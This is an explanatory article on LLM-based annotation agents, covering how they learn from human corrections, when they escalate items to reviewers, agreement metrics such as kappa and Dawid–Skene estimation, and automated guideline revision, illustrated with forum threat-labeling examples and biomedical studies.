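# Annotation agents that learn from human feedback and decide when to ask a human

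## What an annotation agent is and what it learns from

Data annotation means attaching labels to items such as texts, images or recordings so that people can count them, act on them or train software with them. An annotation agent is an AI system that labels items under written guidelines and changes how it labels them in response to feedback. Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The agent labels most items by itself and escalates others, meaning that it passes them to a person instead of accepting its own label. Because human time is scarce, the agent has to learn a lot from few corrections and ask questions where they matter.

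Suppose a forum owner needs to label each of 10,000 comments "threat" or "not a threat". Most are easy to label. "Great match last night" is not a threat, and "I know where you park and I'm bringing a bat" clearly is. "Someone should teach him a lesson" is harder. It may be a call to beat a man up, or a complaint that a politician should lose his seat. Two careful people can disagree about it because the writer names no act and doesn't offer to do anything himself.

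### What the labels are for

The same labels can serve different purposes. A developer can use them as training data to teach a smaller, cheaper classifier to spot threats, or hold them back to evaluate an existing classifier by scoring it against them. For preference labels, a person reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, and the developer trains the chatbot to give more answers of that kind. In content moderation, the label triggers an action, so labeling a comment "threat" may hide it or suspend its writer.

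Researchers also use labels as measurements. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) treat an LLM that codes business plans or pitches as a measuring instrument. They would avoid using an LLM, or limit it to an advisory role under strict human oversight, when a label has legal or material consequences for an individual or when experts disagree about the concept for good reasons. A threat label that can get somebody suspended is close to the first case.

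Wrong labels are common even in widely used datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) lists estimated error rates of 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in text), 23.9% in TACRED (relations between entities) and up to 30% in GoEmotions (emotions in short texts). So gold labels, the ones treated as correct for scoring, are made by people and are sometimes wrong.

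### How people run an annotation project

Klie and colleagues draw a recommended annotation routine from the literature. It starts with a pilot, in which a small team, often the project's managers, labels a few items chosen for their difficulty and drafts the guidelines. Annotators then do the main labeling in batches, ideally with at least two people labeling each item. The managers measure how often the annotators agree and inspect a sample by hand. If a batch falls short, they clarify the guidelines, retrain annotators or send the work back. When labels conflict, a majority vote or an expert decides the final label, a step called adjudication. After a large change to the guidelines, the team may have to redo earlier batches because they follow the old version.

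The *Re3* (2024) project labelled the edits between versions of documents. It began with a pilot on 20 document pairs, assigned three annotators to every sample and held meetings between batches. Agreement between annotators rose as the project went on.

Few projects seem to follow this full routine. Klie and colleagues reviewed 314 papers that introduced text datasets and reported human annotation or validation. About 22% mentioned a pilot, 41% a validation step and only 10% any refinement of the labelling scheme or guidelines. A third reported no estimate of quality. However, one person coded all the papers, and teams may do more than they report.

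A pilot of 100 forum comments might include "Someone should teach him a lesson", which one annotator labels "threat" and another does not. The adjudicator picks "threat", and the team adds a rule that a call for others to hurt a particular person counts as a threat even if the writer takes no part. The rule is more useful than the label because it covers every later comment of the same sort.

### Measuring agreement and error

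Suppose a human marks 10 of those 100 comments as threats, and an agent marks 12, including 8 of the human's 10. If we take the human's labels as the gold standard, the agent has 8 true positives (TP), 4 false positives (FP, false alarms) and 2 false negatives (FN, missed threats).

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the agent's "threat" labels that are right: 8/12, or 67%.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real threats that the agent found: 8/10, or 80%.
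- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An agent that flagged all 100 comments would have perfect recall, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18.

Precision and recall assume that one side is right. Swap the two labellers and, as Klie and colleagues point out, precision turns into recall, which is no use for comparing two annotators of equal standing. Cohen's kappa treats both alike. It takes the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, and subtracts the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label:

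kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the example, the two agree on 94 comments. The agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.12 for "threat" plus 0.90 × 0.88 for "not a threat", or 0.804, so kappa is 0.69.

An agent that marks no threats at all still agrees with the human on 90 comments out of 100, so the agreement rate alone doesn't reveal that it misses every threat. The human uses "not a threat" 90% of the time and the agent always uses it, so expected chance agreement is 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Recall and F1 are also 0, and precision is undefined because the agent never used the "threat" label.

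Two labellers can agree almost perfectly and still get a low kappa when one label is very rare. According to Klie and colleagues, the popular scale that counts 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement has no theoretical foundation. A high kappa also doesn't prove the labels are right, since both labellers can make the same mistake.

### What can change while the model stays fixed

New annotators on a human project usually practise on items with known answers and go over their mistakes. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) observe in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* that people remember these lessons, whereas an LLM needs them in writing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark disease names in medical abstracts. Changing only the prompt, the text that the model receives, raised its F1 from 0.36 with a short instruction to 0.46 with the original human guidelines, and to 0.58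 after a human expert revised those guidelines in light of the model's errors. This is one corpus and one older model, and 0.58 is well below the researchers' own target of 0.8. However, *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also found that two small, fixed moderation models had a higher F1 with fuller policy text than with a bare definition.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how guidelines used to reach the model indirectly. People labeled many examples under the guidelines, and training adjusted the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its labels resembled theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so a new policy requires retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive the policy with the content every time they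 label, so a moderator can edit the policy and run the same model again.

An agent's stored cases can also change. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that keeps a library of past decisions, each with its label, a written reason and a similarity threshold. A new post gets the most common label among the stored cases whose similarity thresholds it meets. When the policy changes, moderators find and relabel the affected cases.

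The escalation threshold is the level of doubt at which the agent hands an item to a human. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that outputs the probability that content violates the policy, and a separate cut-off that turns that probability into a decision. Keeping the cut-off separate makes it easy to adjust. Escalation can work the same way with two cut-offs. For example, the forum's agent might ask about every comment with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

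Retraining changes the model's weights and can pick up patterns that nobody has managed to put into words. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. But the developer has to pay for the labels and the training run, and nobody can tell from the new weights which rule changed.

Editing text is quicker, but it can have unintended effects. Swapping paragraphs for bullet points can shift a model's output, and Palla and colleagues add that a large training set averages out the occasional misunderstanding, while a prompt has no such redundancy. Camuffo and colleagues found that choices such as the prompt's wording or the model used could move results by 12 to 85 percentage points. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that policy text in a prompt is not stable enough on its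 own and needs robust evaluation around it. A new sentence about calls for violence may well change the labels of unrelated comments. The forum's team would therefore have to rescore the agent after each edit on a reference set, a fixed set of carefully labelled comments that the agent never learns from.

The test in *CaseLaw* uses 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, 10,000 of which change label under a revised policy. After the revision, CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model, one whose weights the researchers had adjusted for the task, fell from 77.2% to 65.1% in precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% in recall. These results are evidence against retraining only if the fine-tuned model was also trained on the revised labels. Otherwise they show how much worse a model performs when it is left out of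 date. *CaseLaw* describes its system as "training-free", but this applies only to updates, since Xiaohongshu first trained one component on 100,000 annotated posts.

### What the feedback contains

A corrected label is the simplest kind of feedback. For example, an agent labels the comment "Someone should teach him a lesson" as "not a threat", and a reviewer, the person who checks labels, changes it to "threat". Assuming the reviewer was right, the agent now has the answer for that comment, but not the reason for the change. There are several possible reasons, and each needs a different fix. The guidelines may lack a rule about urging others to harm someone, or the agent may have misapplied an existing rule. The reviewer may also have read the previous comment in the thread, which the agent never received.

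Error categories show which kinds of mistakes are most common. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, sort errors in marking biomedical terms into four categories: the wrong type, the wrong boundaries, a missed term, and a mark where no term exists. They then group the errors by the labels involved and work on the largest group. On the forum, the only possible errors are missed threats and false alarms, and the two labels already show which one occurred. A category adds information there only if it describes the content, such as "veiled threat", "quotation" or "joke between friends". Even then, it doesn't show how many rules are missing, since thirty missed veiled threats may come from one missing rule or from five.

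A written reason gets the team much closer to a rule. For example, "He is urging others to hurt a particular man" can be applied to comments the reviewer has never seen. But it is one person's account, perhaps written after a quick gut decision, and it doesn't settle whether wishing a prison sentence on the man counts as hurting him. Some systems barely use reasons. CaseLaw stores one with every case for auditors to read, but uses only the labels when it takes a vote.

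An aggregate error rate is the number of errors found divided by the number of items checked. The forum's team measures it by drawing an audit sample of accepted comments at random and checking their labels by hand. Six wrong labels in 200 give a rate of 3%, or about 300 errors across the forum if the agent accepted nearly everything. The owner can use this rate to judge whether the agent is fit for use. Corrections to comments that somebody chose to look at can't settle that, however many there are. But the rate doesn't show what to fix, and it is imprecise when the sample is small. With six errors in 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The rate can also hide a serious failure, because if 3% of comments are threats, an agent that misses all of them but labels everything else correctly still has an error rate of only 3%.

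In research, a labeller with 95% accuracy can still bias a study's conclusions if its errors correlate with something the study examines, a point Camuffo and colleagues take from work by Ludwig and others. For example, if the agent misses threats mainly in teenage slang, teenagers on the forum will seem less threatening than they are.

### Two decisions on every comment

For each comment, the agent decides what label to give and whether to ask a human. Changing how it makes either decision alters the other, so if one team improves the labels while another tunes the threshold for asking, each team's changes will affect the other's work.

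In CaseLaw, the same thresholds affect both how posts are labeled and which ones go to human review. A stored case votes on a new post's label only if its similarity to the post reaches that case's own threshold, and a post with no qualifying cases goes to a human. Raising the thresholds therefore sends more posts to people and changes the labels of some of the remaining posts, because fewer cases vote. The scoring also links labeling and asking. Lu and colleagues count each abstention as a miss for the post's true class, so a system that asks more shows lower recall even if the reviewers would have labeled all of those posts correctly.

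Probabilities have the same problem. If the forum's agent gives "Someone should teach him a lesson" a 0.45 probability of being a threat, a person reviews it because the score is between 0.3 and 0.7. After the team adds its rule about calls on others, the probability rises to 0.85, and the agent labels the comment "threat" without review. This saves time if the rule is sound. But "Someone should teach him a lesson in chess" may also rise to 0.85, and no reviewer will see that comment either. Whether the team can trust the 0.85 depends on the agent's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, which a revision can upset.

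The choice of which comments to escalate also affects later labelling, because if people check only those comments, the agent gets corrections only on them. Narrowing the band to 0.4–0.6 gives reviewers fewer comments to check, but it also ends corrections on comments at 0.35. The agent may be wrong about those comments for a reason that nobody will discover, and the next revision of the guidelines can draw only on errors found inside the band.

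## Finding the cause of a disagreement between agent and human

When a reviewer overturns one of the agent's labels, the forum's team knows little more than that the two disagree. The agent isn't always at fault, even though the reviewer usually has the last word. The agent may have broken a clear rule, the guidelines may have no rule for the comment, the reviewer may be wrong, or competent people may read the comment differently. Mistaking one cause for another can make the labels worse. Before considering these causes, the team should check whether the two disagreed only because the reviewer saw more of the thread than the agent did.

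### Four causes and their repairs

The rule the team wrote after its pilot counts calls for others to hurt a particular person as threats, so "Somebody go and break that referee's legs" is a threat. If the agent labels it "not a threat", it has misapplied a clear rule. The team can add the comment to the prompt as a worked example, make the rule more prominent or try a stronger model, and then check whether the mistake recurs. If the team mistakes the error for a gap in the guidelines, it will write a second rule about urging violence. The two rules will differ slightly in wording, and eventually a comment will fall under one but not the other.

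The guidelines don't say how to label a wish such as "I hope his brakes fail on the way home." The writer doesn't threaten to do anything or ask anyone else to, so the agent and the reviewer both had to guess. Whoever owns the guidelines should decide whether wishing serious harm on someone counts, write the decision down and relabel earlier comments of the same kind. If the team corrects only this label, the same disagreement will come up with the next such comment, and if it blames the agent, it may pay for a new model that also has to guess.

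Sometimes the human label is wrong. Suppose the guidelines exclude talk about moves in a game, and a tired reviewer marks "I'm going to murder you in round two, bring a better deck" as a threat. The agent correctly labeled it "not a threat". The team should correct the reviewer's label and check the rest of that reviewer's batch. If the team trusts the reviewer, it may write a rule to fit the mistake, such as counting violent verbs as threats even in talk about games. The agent will apply that rule far more consistently than the reviewer would have, producing false alarms across card-game threads. If the wrong label is also in the reference set, correct answers will lower the agent's score, and the team may reject a good revision as a result.

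Reviewers who know the guidelines well can still interpret "You'll get what's coming to you" differently, with one reading it as a warning and another as a remark about karma. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates such cases from errors, which have causes such as inattention. She calls them "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. In these cases, the team should collect more interpretations, then decide whether to keep the range of answers or impose one, depending on what the labels are for. Marking one reviewer as wrong discards information and trains the agent to be more certain than the reviewers are.

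An easy way to narrow down the cause is to check the guidelines. Someone who has seen neither label looks for a rule that determines how to label the comment. If there is a clear rule, whoever didn't follow it made the mistake. If there isn't, the team can draft a provisional rule and ask several people to use it to label similar comments. If their labels agree, the rule has filled a gap in the guidelines. If they still disagree, more wording probably won't help. These steps take time, so it is useful to know beforehand whether the agent or the human is more likely to be wrong.

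### Estimating who is probably wrong

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. In its example, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) analyses the same ratings again.

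With only two labels, two numbers describe each labeller, as Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of real threats that the labeller catches. Specificity is the probability that the labeller marks a harmless comment as "not a threat". Bayes' theorem then combines everyone's labels on a comment:

probability of a threat = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

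Here *p* is the probability of a threat before anyone labels the comment, *a* is the probability of getting this set of labels if the comment is a threat, and *b* is the probability of getting the same set if it isn't.

Suppose the forum checks only comments that users have reported, and one in five of these is a threat, so *p* is 0.2. The agent has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The agent labels a comment "threat" and the reviewer labels it "not a threat".

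- If the comment is a threat, the agent was right (0.9) and the reviewer missed it (0.2), so *a* = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- If it is harmless, the agent raised a false alarm (0.2) and the reviewer was right (0.95), so *b* = 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.
- The probability of a threat is 0.2 × 0.18 / (0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.19) = 0.036 / 0.188, or about 0.19.

Since *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the two labels almost cancel out and the probability stays close to the original 0.2. The reviewer is probably right, but only because most reported comments are harmless. Nearly one in five of these disputed comments is a real threat, which may justify another look.

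The same calculation for every combination of labels gives these figures for 1,000 reported comments:

| Agent's label | Reviewer's label | Comments | Real threats among them | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Threat | 152 | 144 | 0.95 |
| Threat | Not a threat | 188 | 36 | 0.19 |
| Not a threat | Threat | 48 | 16 | 0.33 |
| Not a threat | Not a threat | 612 | 4 | less than 0.01 |

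The agent and the reviewer disagree on 236 comments, and the reviewer is wrong about 68 of them, or 29%. When the reviewer marks a threat that the agent passed, the reviewer is wrong twice as often as right, because harmless comments far outnumber the threats the agent misses. The reviewer raises false alarms on only 5% of the 800 harmless comments, but that is 40 comments, and the agent labels 32 of them correctly. The agent misses only 20 threats, and the reviewer catches 16 of them.

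The forum doesn't know these rates at the start. The Dawid–Skene method estimates them together with the true labels, in a loop:

1. Give every comment a starting probability of being a threat, such as the share of its labellers who chose "threat".
2. Treat the probabilities as fractions, so that a comment at 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a threat and 0.2 of a harmless comment. For each labeller, add up the fractions of threats in the comments they marked "threat" and divide by the fractions of threats in all the comments they labelled. That is their new sensitivity. Work out specificity in the same way from the harmless fractions. The average probability over all comments is the new *p*.
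3. Put the new numbers into the formula and recalculate every comment's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Raykar and colleagues warn that the loop can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so they suggest running it from several starting points. The loop also often ends with error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible. Their software avoids this by starting each labeller with about eight imaginary ratings for each true label, 60% of them correct.

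Labels from one agent and one reviewer aren't enough to estimate the rates. The labels produce four combinations whose shares must add up to 1, so they give only three independent numbers, while the method has five unknowns (*p* and two rates for each labeller). Many different sets of rates would therefore fit the labels equally well. Adding a third labeller gives seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which is usually just enough. Alternatively, the team can measure both labellers on the reference set, provided its labels are sound.

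With more labellers, the method can overrule a majority. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give an example in which two of three annotators choose a label, but its probability is only 0.11 because the label is rare and those two often choose it by mistake. They also applied the method to labels from crowdworkers, who marked which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, for 45 words and with up to 25 labels per sentence. Most sentences got a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. That estimate comes from the method itself, though, so it depends on the method's assumptions.

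The method's main assumption is that, once the true label is fixed, one labeller's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Only then can the team multiply 0.9 by 0.2. Raykar and colleagues admit that this isn't true in general, because nearly all radiologists spot an advanced cancer. If the agent and reviewer tend to mislabel the same comments, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The method also assumes that each labeller's rates are the same for all comments. The agent's 0.9 may be an average of 0.95 on plain English and 0.6 on teenage slang, and the team would need the lower figure for a disagreement about slang.

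Finally, the method assumes that every comment has one true label. Suppose ten reviewers with the rates above split five to five on "You'll get what's coming to you". The formula gives a 99% probability of a threat, because these reviewers rarely label harmless comments as threats but often miss real threats. If the comment is ambiguous, that 99% is meaningless. The method also can't detect that the guidelines are missing a rule, because it uses only the labels, not the text of the comment or the guidelines.

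### Finding gaps in the guidelines

An agent's low-confidence labels may reveal a missing rule before any reviewer objects. *Co-DETECT* (Xiong, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that collects these cases for an expert. The expert supplies draft guidelines and 500 to 1,000 texts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labels each text with a confidence rating. When its confidence is low, the model also explains what the guidelines leave unclear and proposes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

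Rules written for single texts tend to be too narrow, so the tool converts the descriptions of unclear cases into numerical representations of their meaning and sorts similar ones into groups of 10 to 20. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then writes a more general description and rule for each group. Xiong and colleagues found that the model was more likely to make things up when a group had more than 20 cases, and that groups of fewer than five could lead to overly specific rules. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 merges overlapping groups so that similar cases don't get conflicting rules. The expert accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion, then reruns the labelling with the expanded guidelines.

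One example is the post "Always happens when you beat a leftist, always". GPT-4.1 isn't sure whether to classify it as hate speech and reports 60% confidence, since "beat" could mean violence or winning a debate. One suggested rule would treat posts about political groups as not hateful unless they contain slurs against protected groups. This would settle the label without settling what "beat" means, even though the draft guidelines in the same example count calls for violence as hate speech. An expert who accepted the rule too quickly would exempt calls for violence against political groups that contain no such slurs.

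In a small evaluation, ten people tried the tool for about 45 minutes each on texts from their own fields. Five were co-authors of the paper, though they hadn't used the workflow before. Nine participants thought the tool could help them find unclear cases they hadn't known about, but four worried that it would overlook others. Three participants then checked 41 randomly chosen texts against the descriptions of the groups the texts were in, and judged 33 (80%) well described.

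Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label three existing datasets before and after one round of changes to the guidelines. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.25 on hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 on negative emotions and from 0.03 to 0.33 on positive emotions. The score on positive emotions started so low because the model rarely marked any emotion that the original guidelines didn't name. All three final scores are still low. Both emotion tests use GoEmotions, in which up to 30% of labels may be wrong, so some of the remaining "errors" may be correct answers. The test also doesn't show whether an expert could have found the same gaps in the guidelines by reading a few hundred texts unaided.

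Because Co-DETECT looks for low confidence, it can't find a gap when the agent labels the affected cases confidently. If the agent confidently labels every wish for brake failure "not a threat", Co-DETECT won't flag any of them. Xiong and colleagues name this reliance on stated confidence as their main limitation. The forum would also need to examine cases where the agent confidently disagrees with reviewers.

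### What remains after the rules are clear

ANT-A, a benchmark for annotation agents, gives an idea of how much disagreement remains after a serious attempt to clarify the rules. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it from seven datasets of 1,500 items each, covering medical, shopping and general material in text and images. They also used it to test ANT-OR, their method for revising an agent's prompts after errors.

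All ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset as a pilot. The organisers looked for systematic disagreements that came from unclear guidelines, collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Then five of the ten annotators labelled each of the 1,500 items without seeing one another's labels.

Ke and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Even after the clarification, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 across six datasets. For the seventh, in which annotators mark medical terms within a text, they used F1 because kappa doesn't suit that task. Kappa was highest for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories and lowest for deciding whether a text raised a disease-privacy issue, which had only two possible labels. Having many categories evidently doesn't make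 a task contentious if the rules separate them well.

The kappa of 0.39 may overstate the disagreement because kappa can be low when one of two labels is rare. Social text classification is better evidence of real disagreement. It has 15 categories and a kappa of 0.45, and about 23% of the labels differed from all four other annotators' labels for the same item.

Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks, not to inconsistent readings of the rules. That is probably too strong. Fifty pilot items across 15 categories is about three per category, too few to reveal every gap in the rules, and professionals make slips too. The remaining disagreement is some mixture of gaps, slips and genuine differences, and the proportions can't be determined from the kappas.

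### One answer or a spread of answers

Suppose the forum's reviewers still disagree about "You'll get what's coming to you" after clarification. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a project should decide in advance what such a disagreement means. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators all apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views, and disagreement may be a real difference in belief or an error.

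To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and its kappa was 0.20. The second judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech in detailed guidelines, and its kappa was 0.78. The third made the same judgment with only a one-paragraph definition, and its kappa was 0.15. Annotators given so short a definition seem to rely on their own opinions, so it is hard to infer the cause of a disagreement when the guidelines are thin.

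The experiment also shows a limit to the test of drafting a rule and seeing whether people agree. Detailed guidelines increased agreement among these annotators on posts about which people evidently hold different beliefs. Agreement therefore shows that a rule can settle a case, but not that the rule's answer is right.

A single answer is useful in moderation. Users expect the forum to treat similar comments alike, and they can read and challenge a written rule but not a reviewer's private instinct. Single answers also make quality control possible, because every disagreement is a problem that somebody can investigate. But guidelines never cover everything, and whoever writes them chooses whose belief counts. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a team shares that tendency, clearer guidelines may make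 the bias consistent without removing it.

Plank argues for keeping the spread of human labels. One study she cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and a majority vote erases that variation. Some projects instead discard items with low agreement, which wastes data and can make the trained model worse. A developer can avoid both practices by training the model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label (for example, 60% of readers saw a threat) and scoring its predicted proportions against the human ones. As of 2022, though, learning directly from such labels had shown more promise with images than with language, and many papers proposing these methods still scored them against single gold labels.

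Preserving the spread of labels also preserves mistakes. If a tired reviewer labels the card-game comment a "threat" by mistake, that label looks the same as a sincere minority view, and Plank lists separating errors from meaningful variation as an open problem. Measuring the spread is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item.

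As a compromise, ANT-A counts a model's label as correct if at least two of the five annotators chose it. This works reasonably well with 15 categories. With only two labels, however, either answer counts as correct when the annotators split three to two, so the agent can't be marked wrong on the items where people disagree most.

The purpose of escalation depends on whether a comment should have one correct answer or a spread of acceptable ones. If the guidelines should settle on one answer, the agent should send a contested comment to somebody with the authority to change the guidelines, because an ordinary reviewer would only add another interpretation. That person's decision becomes a rule, and if the rule works, the agent should need to ask about such comments less often.

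If the labels should preserve the spread of readers' opinions, one person's label gives little information about it. Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment a threat. If a random panel of five labels the comment, the share who call it a threat has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes a panel of 100. The team would have to escalate fewer comments and send each to many more people. An agent that correctly predicts a 60/40 split gains little from asking, even though readers are divided, so it should ask about comments whose split it can't predict.

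The usual check on confidence, which compares it with the majority label, is also unreliable when readers disagree. On comments where 60% of readers see a threat, the majority label is always "threat". An agent that gives each of these comments a 0.6 probability of being a threat will look underconfident, even though 0.6 matches the share of readers who see one.

The forum has to hide a comment or leave it up, so somebody must turn a 60/40 split into a decision. The prescriptive approach fits that job better, with contested comments going to the owner of the guidelines. A researcher who wants to know how threatened the forum's users feel needs the spread of labels and should pay for the panel. Both the forum and the researcher should store each reviewer's label separately, because it costs almost nothing and nobody can reconstruct the individual labels from a majority vote.

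## Turning recurring errors into revised guidelines and stored cases

Sorting the disagreements by cause shows the forum's team which comments the agent mislabelled because a rule was missing, unclear or badly applied. Someone then has to work out what those errors have in common and address it in the text the agent reads, with a rule, a worked example or both.

Researchers have used language models for parts of this job since at least 2023. That year, Pryzant and colleagues published ProTeGi, which improves prompts automatically. A model reads a batch of errors, criticises the prompt and edits it to address the criticism, and a search procedure keeps the edits that score best. OpenAI described a more manual process for moderation policies the same year. Its policy experts labelled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples using only the written policy. Where the labels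 differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarified the policy and tried again. Newer methods automate more of this process, including choosing which errors to work on.

### From a missed disease name to a new rule

The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues runs the whole loop on biomedical texts, where the agent must mark terms such as disease names and label each by type.

1. The model labels ten documents under the current guidelines.
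2. A program compares the result with the gold labels. A mark is correct only if it covers exactly the right characters and has the right type.
3. The program groups the errors by the label the model gave and the label it should have given, then picks the largest group.
4. The model receives those errors next to cases it got right, and describes what separates them.
5. It turns the description into one general rule with the form IF, THEN, EXCEPT. The last part limits the rule, to prevent false alarms.
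6. It inserts the rule into the guidelines. The prompt for this step includes correctly labelled cases and tells the model to avoid changes that would reverse them.
7. The model labels the same ten documents again. If F1 has risen, the new guidelines stay and the loop repeats. If it hasn't, the program discards the revision and stops. The loop also stops once F1 reaches 0.9.

In the NCBI Disease corpus, a set of medical abstracts, the type "DiseaseClass" covers families of diseases and general conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed seven of these mentions in the first round. For example, it marked none of the three conditions in "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". It did much better on sentences such as "X is an autosomal recessive disorder", where the word "disorder" indicates the type. The original guidelines illustrate DiseaseClass with almost exactly that phrase,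 so a human trainee could easily have learned to rely on the same word.

GPT-5's diagnosis was that conditions in a list of features were being dropped as mere symptoms. Its rule, in simpler words, was:

- IF a phrase names a clinical condition and appears in a list of features, for example after "patients with",
- THEN mark it and every other condition in the list as DiseaseClass, using the shortest adequate phrase,
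- EXCEPT when it only modifies something that isn't a disease, such as a gene, or names a general process.

The version added to the guidelines was a new section listing typical openings ("characterized by", "presenting with") and words to leave alone ("symptoms", "carcinogenesis"). After the revision, GPT-5 missed one DiseaseClass mention instead of seven. It also corrected its labels for five specific diseases that it had marked as modifiers, although nobody had asked for a rule about those.

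The revision also caused a new mistake. One abstract describes a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver", and GPT-5 now marked "copper accumulation" as a DiseaseClass, where the gold labels have nothing. The error is easy to understand because the phrase follows one of the openings in the new section, but better wording might not prevent it. In their 2025 pilot on the same corpus, Kim and colleagues explain that two medical reference lists determined which terms counted as diseases, and give "iron overload" as one that did. An annotator can't distinguish iron overload from copper accumulation by grammar and has to look them up, so the agent probably needs the reference lists more than another rule. Kim and colleagues propose this as future work.

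### How much the revisions gained

Kim and colleagues tested the loop on three datasets: NCBI Disease, BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) and BioRED (six types of biomedical term). For each dataset, they used ten documents for revision and another 100 for evaluation. They ran reasoning versions of GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek, and compared a bare prompt, the original human guidelines and the revised guidelines. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if revision had made no difference.

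| Dataset | Model | F1, bare prompt | F1, human guidelines | F1, revised guidelines | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
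| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | less than 0.001 |
| BioRED | Gemini | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement came from the existing human-written guidelines. Revising them added 0.01 to 0.03 in eight of the nine comparisons and 0.05 in the other, GPT-5 on BioRED. Only four of the nine gains are significant at the 5% level, even with one-sided tests, which roughly halve the p-values. With two-sided tests, only the BioRED result for GPT-5 would clearly remain significant. Still, all nine changes were gains, which would be unlikely if revision had no effect.

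The p-values also come from resampling only the 100 evaluation documents, so they don't measure how the gain would vary if the loop had started with a different ten documents for revision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ten may be too few, since a sample that small can easily miss a common error.

Despite the false alarm about copper, GPT-5's recall on the 100 NCBI documents rose from 0.68 to 0.71 and its precision from 0.78 to about 0.82. The resulting F1 score of 0.76 is still well below the agreement of roughly 0.875 between that corpus's human annotators. Kim and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's two rounds on BioRED cost only $3.98 and took 28 minutes.

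A weak model may not benefit from guidelines at all. In preliminary tests of small models, Llama3-8B scored 0.10 with a bare prompt, 0.07 with the human guidelines and 0.05 with the revised guidelines. If a forum runs a small model to save money, adding even excellent rules could make its labels worse.

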